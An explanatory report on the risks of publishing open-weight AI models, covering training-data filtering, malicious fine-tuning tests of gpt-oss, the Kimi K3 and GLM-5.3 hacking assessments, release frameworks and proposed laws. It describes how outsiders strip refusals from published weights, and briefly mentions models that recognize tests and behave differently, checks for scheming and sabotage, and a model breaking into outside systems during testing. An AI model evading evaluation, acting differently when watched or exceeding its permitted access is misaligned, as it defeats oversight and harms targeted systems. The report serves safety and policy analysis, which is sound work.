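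Suitable data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a dataset from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous data to be harder to collect. The difficulty of getting data protects protein models less, because most of the sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the sensitive data or to the models.

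Filtering also denies the knowledge to people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an alternative in which the developer confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a separate part of the model during training. The developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to trusted users. So far, researchers have tried this only on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

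### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, so it works best against dangers that depend on facts found in a limited set of documents. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that much of dangerous biology is like this, because a model has to read which reagents and conditions worked in a particular experiment and cannot easily work them out by reasoning. The company warns that a capable enough model might still deduce what the filter removed.

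Hacking depends much less on separate facts, because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing programs. If a developer filtered every article about a common type of memory error out of the training data, the model would be worse at attacking software with that error, but also worse at writing code that avoids it. Security staff test their own networks with the same techniques that criminals use to break in. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attack and defense.

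Developers can also add hacking skills late in training, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Filtering the original training data would do little to stop an attacker from trying the same thing.

Filtering training data also does not work well against harmful behavior that takes no special knowledge, such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into abusive output, possibly because a model has to recognize abuse to avoid it.

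Filtering is weakest in hacking, where the lag is only a few months, but more useful in biology, where defenses can take years to prepare.

### What developers of open models actually do

The review by Casper and colleagues lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, resistance to tampering, testing models under attack, staged release and tracing models after release. Tracing could help investigators identify the model a criminal used and where it came from, though it would not prevent misuse. Developers can embed identifying marks in the weights, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make many of them undetectable.

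The review leaves open whether tamper resistance can ever be a meaningful barrier, since an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is more positive about filtering, but its assessment there is not independent, because its first two authors also led the *Deep Ignorance* study.

Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 language models from ten developers. Six reports mention choosing training data with safety in mind, but some do so in three sentences or fewer, and some mean the data for later training, not the original data. None mentions tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model, gpt-oss, by tampering with it before release. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, whose successors were among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, mention none of these measures. Developers may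 use methods that they do not report.

There is little public evidence that the strongest models of 2026 are different. Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia AI describes data filtering as one of the most durable defenses, but the example it gives from Z.AI's own practice is the staged release of GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines still calls data filtering a research question. It decided to publish Inkling after testing versions without refusals and finding they added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

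Developers have weak incentives to do more to filter their training data. Filtering can leave a model with less legitimate scientific knowledge, and customers see no direct benefit. An attacker also needs only one strong open-weight model trained without a filter, so a developer that filters its data gives the public little protection until its rivals do the same.

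## Testing a model before its weights are published

Outsiders can cheaply undo most safeguards in a published model, so a developer's most important safety decision is whether to publish it. Developers test models beforehand to help them decide. They took the testing procedure from closed models, whose developers can correct mistakes after release. Developers lose the means to do this once the weights are public.

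### Six steps, with and without control

Many large AI companies have written safety policies that work as if-then commitments (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If a model's tested ability in a dangerous field crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. Crossing a low threshold might restrict the model to verified users, and crossing a high one might keep it off the market. Nearly all the published policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After setting thresholds, a company tests the model, decides what to do, releases it, watches how people use it and revises its safeguards.

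| Step | Hosted model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | Filters and bans can absorb some of the risk | The threshold has to be lower, because filters and bans don't come with the weights |
| Test | Evaluators examine the service that customers will use | Evaluators also have to examine what outsiders could make of the model |
| Decide | The developer can change its mind | The decision to publish is final |
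| Release | Access can widen and then narrow again | Access can widen in stages, but cannot narrow after publication |
| Watch | The developer reads logs and investigates accounts | The developer sees only indirect signs of misuse |
| Revise | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only the users who choose to install it |

Tse and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for an open-weight model by considering four things together: where people will run it, who might misuse it, the most a skilled user could do with it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publication gives the weights to everyone from amateurs to well-funded teams, so an ability that is tolerable in a hosted service can be too dangerous in a download. Tse and colleagues don't quantify this difference and ask for an overall judgment, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model. The judgment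 can also change over time. A model that can break into poorly maintained hospital networks might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once the hospitals have replaced their old systems.

Some monitoring is still possible after publication. Tse and colleagues propose looking for modified copies on public sites, sharing warnings between companies, and using abuse of similar hosted models as a clue to what people do with downloaded ones. If a developer learns this way that criminals are using its model, it can warn likely victims and be more careful with its next release.

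### Training a model toward harm in order to measure it

A simple safety test is to ask a model dangerous questions and count how often it refuses. This reveals little about the risks of a model that anyone can retrain. On one test about creating biological threats, human experts score about 20%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero in its released form because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and improved its ability in biology, the model scored higher than the experts.

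Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker might do with the model, in a study by Wallace and colleagues dated August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training tools to fine-tune the model as such an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result.

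For biology, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for solving problems using a web browser. The training material included published question sets, data made with specialists, and laboratory instructions with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player breaks into a prepared program to find hidden text.

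The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Training gpt-oss for hacking barely improved its results. Every version scored below o3, and without hints no model solved any of the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a copy of a program on their own computer, but would probably attract attention by doing so against a live system.

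According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training did not bring the larger gpt-oss model to the "High" level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI published the weights.

Such a test finds the worst that the testers could achieve with their methods and budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that the hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate tools might have gotten more out of the model. Casper and colleagues list ways to change a model besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or compressing it, which researchers have not yet studied thoroughly as attacks on tamper-resistant safeguards.

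Z.AI's GLM models show how much a testing team could miss. None of the extra methods Wallace and colleagues tried for hacking added more than four percentage points. A year later, Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further training alone. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Z.AI may have spent more than the attacker OpenAI imagined could. But published weights stay available while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a worst-case test becomes less reliable over time.

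The meaning of a test result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang finds that developers often leave this unstated or describe it inconsistently, and proposes that before testing they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A test showing that a model is safe against a lone amateur with a week is little evidence that it is safe against a state laboratory with two years.

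### Comparing a model with what is already public

OpenAI also assessed gpt-oss's marginal risk, the extra danger from releasing it when other models and tools are already available. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

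Thinking Machines relied on the same comparison in July 2026 for its Inkling models. It ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organizations. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines' own test of versions without refusals was milder than OpenAI's because it did not also train the models to be better at biology or hacking.

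The comparison makes sense for a model that is weaker than others already available, since withholding it would protect almost nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up. If each new model scores three points higher on a hacking test than the best open-weight model before it, each developer can call its own contribution small. After ten releases, though, the public has a model that scores 30 points higher, and nobody decided that this was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to also consider a model's total danger. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. The argument is weakest for developers that publish the strongest open-weight models, as Moonshot AI and Z.AI did in the summer of 2026.

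Judging total danger is harder, because tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that a model lacks one. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who made this point in testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a closed model is can release it as a service and monitor it closely, but if the model's weights would be public, the only cautious response is to wait.

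### Green, yellow and red

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, turns test results into a decision by sorting models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others strip of safeguards or train for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects through whatever channels exist |
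| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer an API while evaluating publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as a set level of hacking or biological ability | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The rules for open-weight models differ most from those for closed models in the yellow zone. A closed model in that zone can stay on sale for years behind customer checks and filters. An open-weight model loses those protections when its weights are published, so the yellow zone can only be a holding stage. Either the model stays restricted, in which case it isn't open-weight, or the developer eventually decides that it belongs in the green zone. The model can move to green without changing, because the risk can also fall when defenders repair their systems.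 Nobody can withdraw a published model, so if new evidence puts one in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures for others to take.

They also recommend more testing for stronger models. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most thorough tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below that level needs only simplified tests. They call for continuous monitoring even though they admit that the methods for it are underdeveloped.

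Staged release lets a developer do some of its monitoring before it decides whether to publish the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with API access for a few users, widens to the public under monitoring, and may end with open weights. Before publishing the weights, a developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on its own computers, to see how people try to change the model while it can still cut them off. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this as a trial run would usually not restrict the fine-tuning data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. This may allow some harm, though on a smaller scale than after publication.

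The framework leaves the choice of zone to the developer. It cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release without naming the zone the model was in.

### Kimi K3, four days before publication

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI did not finish assessing the previous leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, until 8 July, 22 days after its weights came out.

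The testers used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks starts from a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
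| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running any code the attacker chooses, which can give the attacker control of the target. But it finished the simulated network once, which only four models, all closed, had done in the testers' earlier work. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build or carry out attacks.

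The testers called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some tests, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. As in the British institute's earlier study, the simulated network was undefended and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

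Two features of the test make K3 look less dangerous than it might be in practice. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. The difference between what a criminal can easily get from K3 and from a closed model is therefore smaller than it appears from the scores. The testers also reported no attempt to train K3 further, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so the scores are for the model as Moonshot served it.

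Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the assessment. According to TechInformed, the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, with extra conditions for businesses that sell access to K3 or build large products on it. The assessment offers some support for the company's decision, since it put K3 well behind the best closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise treated K3's zero out of 41 as a sign that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat. But K3's result is little evidence about later models. The same article reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced 18 days after Moonshot published K3's weights, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench.

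### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, Axios reported. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than expected. Selected security partners got access in controlled settings. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, and the company's Li Zixuan described the delay as two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026).

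There is no public record of what the partners tested or found. Z.AI's model card gives scores for coding, hacking and other skills, but it gives no results from the safety evaluation and describes no changes made because of it. Its scores on the main hacking benchmarks are the same as those Z.AI gave on 14 August, so they offer no sign that the company reduced the model's hacking ability in between. Z.AI may have trained the model to refuse more requests, but anyone with the weights could undo that.

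GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files. GLM-5.3's licence requires an organization with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. The Italian technology company noze notes that Z.AI decides the scope of that review, and that for smaller companies the licence works much like MIT. The condition could influence a few giant cloud providers, but it would not apply to a criminal group running its own copy.

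The partners' two weeks with the model were short compared with the repair work ahead. At the launch, Z.AI reported that its models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Of these, 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Software makers commonly ask for embargoes so they can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Two weeks after the launch, anyone could download the model and search the same projects with it.

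The delay also did not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses Z.AI's former name, reports that the company had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, by 27 August. Z.AI released Flash under the MIT licence, without the review condition.

Outside warnings did not visibly change the release schedule. On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, linked to Z.AI's announcement and wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.AI had grounds to discount the warning, because OpenAI is a competitor and its own experimental model had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Z.AI published the weights eleven days after Brockman's warning. The model's Hugging Face page has since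 recorded 410,074 downloads in a single month and lists 37 compressed versions, which can run on less powerful machines.

### When testers can inform but not stop

A test whose result no one can enforce affects a release only if the developer chooses to act on it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both used their own tests in deciding whether to publish, and the tests may well have influenced those decisions. Yet the weights of gpt-oss, Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were all published. These four cases can't show how often a bad result prevents publication, because a company that holds a model back for safety reasons may never announce it.

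A developer can make its tests more binding by stating in advance which results would stop a release. Otherwise it can decide what a bad score means after seeing it, when customers are already waiting. Thinking Machines has promised to publish such stop conditions but says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Tse and colleagues provide a red zone, but the company that wants to publish the model decides whether it belongs there.

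Outside testers can do more if they get the weights early. Through an API they can test the model as the developer serves it, but they need the weights to alter it freely and find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend giving auditors full access before release. Such testing requires the developer's consent and takes time. Four days' notice, as with Kimi K3, would leave little time to act on a serious finding, even if the developer wanted to.

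Test results can still help people who have no say over the release. The K3 assessment found that a downloadable model could sometimes carry out a whole attack on a poorly defended network, which gives small companies a reason to install updates and limit what a single stolen password can open. It also gave governments a measurement to use when deciding what to require of the next developer. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies already recognize restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for imposing one after a worrying test. Without legal power to delay publication, testers mainly help by giving defenders an earlier and more accurate warning.

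## Laws that decide whether weights may be published

The British and American testers who examined Kimi K3 could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release. The European Union has some power of this kind, and Chinese ministries and members of the US Congress have proposed more. Before publication, a government can require a developer to run tests, disclose the results or ask permission. Afterward, it can fine the developer and make websites delete the files, but it cannot find or erase the copies people have already downloaded.

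| Law or proposal | Before the weights are public | Afterward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce the risks | The European Commission can request a recall and fine a developer that refuses | In force |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers must publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | The state can penalize developers that did not | Enacted |
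| White House review | Developers can offer the government early access, but the review reportedly leaves out open-weight models | No powers | In use |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a release that threatens imminent catastrophe | Orders would bind the developer and those acting with it | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | The government could refuse a release | SAFE AI would add emergency halting orders | Bill and discussion draft |
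| China's export proposal | Developers must register, and may need a licence, before exporting listed technology | Technology that is already public falls outside | Proposed, with registration already required |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A developer comes under the Act by making a model available in the EU, for example by posting it on Hugging Face (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). A Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face therefore has duties under the Act even if it has no office in Europe.

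Providers of these models have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, to inform companies that build on the model, to follow a policy for respecting copyright, and to publish a summary of the training data. Those that release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains, but must still meet the other two. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the exemption as a notable exception among AI rules, many of which don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

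The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold now under review. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models below that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep them secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

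The Act leaves some doubt about which licences count as free and open-source. De Gregorio noted in 2025 that a strict reading, which would also require the release of training data, would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose one might let dangerous models avoid scrutiny. That risk is limited because a model loses the exemption at the systemic-risk threshold whatever its licence. But the loose reading could still miss a dangerous model that took little computing to train and that the Commission has not yet added to the list of systemic-risk models.

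Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including DeepSeek R1, into compliance. The provider of a hosted model can comply with a request within hours by shutting off the service in Europe. The provider of a published model can delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same. Businesses using the model would probably stop too, because they answer to customers and regulators, but a criminal with a copy can ignore the recall and pass the files on.

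De Gregorio traces this weakness to the rules' assumption that the provider stays in control. He found that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, included commitments to protect unreleased weights from theft and to monitor models after release. Neither does much about a model that strangers run on their own machines. The EU has since completed the Code, so details may differ from his account, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them.

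The Act may therefore matter most before publication. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and if no safeguard would survive publication, keeping the weights private may be the only way to do that. The Act doesn't say this explicitly or require approval before release, so the Commission would have to make the argument against a particular developer, possibly a Chinese one with little to lose in Europe.

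### State laws and the White House review

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft that closely follows them. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their weights from theft and decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it.

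SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the report. It does not exempt foreign companies, but its heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, which could leave out some open-weight developers. Neither state requires a developer to get permission, so a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing an honest account of a model's dangers on the same day as its weights.

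At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary programme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In practice the programme has had more force than its voluntary status suggests. According to an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July.

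According to press reports that Cooley cites, the US government's AI risk review does not apply to open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta to show why this is odd. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The reported policy would require a review for a closed release but not for this one, which Meta could never take back.

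The arrangement also gives customers a reason to prefer open-weight models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was pushing the market toward open weights from China. If the government delays an American closed model for a month while a Chinese open one is free to download, some businesses will choose the Chinese one. Delaying only closed models therefore makes American companies less competitive and does nothing about the models that criminals can modify.

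### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go further than the state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began the FRONTIER Act together. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model to include making it available for modification or copying, and it lists the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification" of an existing model. For example, a company that had sold access to a model for six months and then published its weights would have to issue a new risk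 report by the day of publication if the change was serious enough to call for a new assessment.

The July text would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding and renewed it. Since an order could apply to particular "channels of access", the Secretary could let a company keep selling a model through an API but forbid it to publish the weights. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation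 per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

These orders would be much weaker once the weights were public. By their terms, they would cover any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A stranger who had downloaded the model would be in none of these groups. It is less clear whether a site such as Hugging Face would be acting in concert with a developer if it left the files up after learning of the order, and a court would probably have to decide.

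The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects an argument that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made for their own releases, that a model adds little danger if similar ones are already public. The July text disregards information available elsewhere in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. Yet the definition also counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's published weights make it available. The drafters would need to clarify which reading they intend, because under the second, each dangerous release makes the next one easier to defend.

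The July text covers foreign developers that operate in American or foreign commerce and train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Computing is only a rough guide to danger, so the bill would not cover a developer that reached a dangerous ability with less. Most of the continuing duties, such as publishing a framework and paying for an annual audit, apply only to companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Assessment by a licensed outside organization starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The emergency orders have no such minimum, but the Commerce Department would struggle to collect a fine from a Beijing company with few American assets.

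The other two bills rely more on control before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. By the usual estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, they would by then have passed today's best closed models.

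Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how either bill treats open weights or foreign developers. Both would apply to open weights if their definitions of release include publishing them. A bill introduced in September 2025 explicitly covers open-source release. It would forbid any deployment unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over its weights and training data on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

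Requiring approval before publication suits open weights better than relying on emergency orders. To stop a publication by emergency order, officials have to learn of the danger, gather evidence and act before the files go out. With Kimi K3, they would have had 11 days. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait while officials work. But harmless models have to wait too, and the rule does nothing about a developer abroad that never applies.

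### China's export proposal

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has the most direct control over whether new ones appear. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

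On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. The proposal does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant partly to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

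The proposal appears to treat publishing a restricted model's weights as an export. The ministry promised simplified licensing for "open-source technology exports", which implies that open release is an export. It also said that the controls would not apply to anything developers or researchers had already made public in open-source releases or academic papers. A company would have to deal with the ministry once, before publication, and nobody would need permission to copy the files afterward.

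*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV listed the rules' thresholds for large models as more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, or ability among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have met the parameter threshold had Moonshot not already published it. The rules would also ban the export of models trained on what the government calls "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data". Only these data rules and similar limits on agents for sensitive uses concern what a model contains or does. The numerical thresholds concern size and rank, so they could cover a model with no particular hacking ability and miss a small one that has it.

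The account also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment, and Stan's publication had not verified the post. If the post is accurate, both companies registered in less than a week, which suggests a light procedure.

The public consultation on the proposal closed on 15 November. Companies had to register certain overseas transfers from the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. The proposal has not stopped companies from publishing strong models so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement.

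The White House review reportedly covers closed models but not open-weight ones, while the Chinese ministries' proposal covers weights that go abroad but not API access. The Chinese approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a developer can still cut off a user who reaches its model through an API. But the ministries designed the proposal for several purposes, including competition with the United States, and a licence that protects Chinese technology won't necessarily protect foreign hospitals.

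Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would lead the Chinese government to end open releases, since it already monitors online communication closely and the largest models need expensive machines. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead it to do so. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both more open source and stronger risk awareness, which Webster reads as a balance the leadership has yet to strike. Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

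### Whether to ban dangerous weights

Most people in this dispute say they oppose a general ban on open-weight models, but they disagree about what a government should do with a model that fails a safety test.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that reviews without a ban would have no force. He would apply the same tests to open and closed models and outlaw those that fail, whatever their origin. He rejects the objection that a ban would bind only the law-abiding, comparing it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, he writes, and public safety improves. To use a banned model, a criminal would need to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud provider such as Amazon, and both are subject to American law.

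His argument is strongest for a very large model that the government bans before its release. Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, so an attacker would have to find both the files and a provider willing to run them. The argument is weaker for smaller and compressed models, which run on ordinary hardware. It also weakens quickly after publication, because anyone who has the files can share them without Hugging Face, as happened with Meta's first Llama model in 2023. The comparison with guns fails at that point because one saved copy of a model can supply everybody, while smugglers have to bring in each gun.

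MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore computers and companies. He proposes cooperating with China, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if it made compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market.

Stout takes nearly the opposite view. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that existing American laws are poorly suited to a ban:

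- Placing a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.
- Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get freely.
- The law on economic emergencies exempts informational materials, an exemption that courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Z.AI is on the Entity List, and its GLM-5.3 still had more than 400,000 downloads in a month on an American site, which supports his point about the list. These are obstacles under current law, though, and Congress could pass a new law.

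Stout wants companies to guard their APIs, secure their laboratories and keep open models available to defenders. He believes a ban would mainly protect a few American firms from competition. Monitoring APIs more closely might slow distillation, which he regards as the real grievance against Moonshot, but it would do little against someone who already has a capable model on their own server. His case therefore depends on defenders gaining more from open models than attackers do, which he supports more with argument than evidence. He does cite DARPA, the American defense research agency, which released open-source AI systems for finding software flaws.

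De Gregorio proposes a middle option that would restrict a model's release only if tests show it has a specific dangerous ability, such as reliably building attacks on critical software flaws. This requires tests that governments trust and can finish before publication, and they don't yet have tests that meet both conditions.

### The industry letter

The dispute became a lobbying campaign in July 2026, when members of the Trump administration raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the president on 22 July to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that it would raise their costs and entrench the biggest American companies. Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signers at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Within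 days it had 77, including OpenAI and Google.

The signers asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and address unlawful distillation through narrow legal measures. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and give defenders the same tools that attackers already use. ComplexDiscovery notes that many of the signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Meta publishes weights itself.

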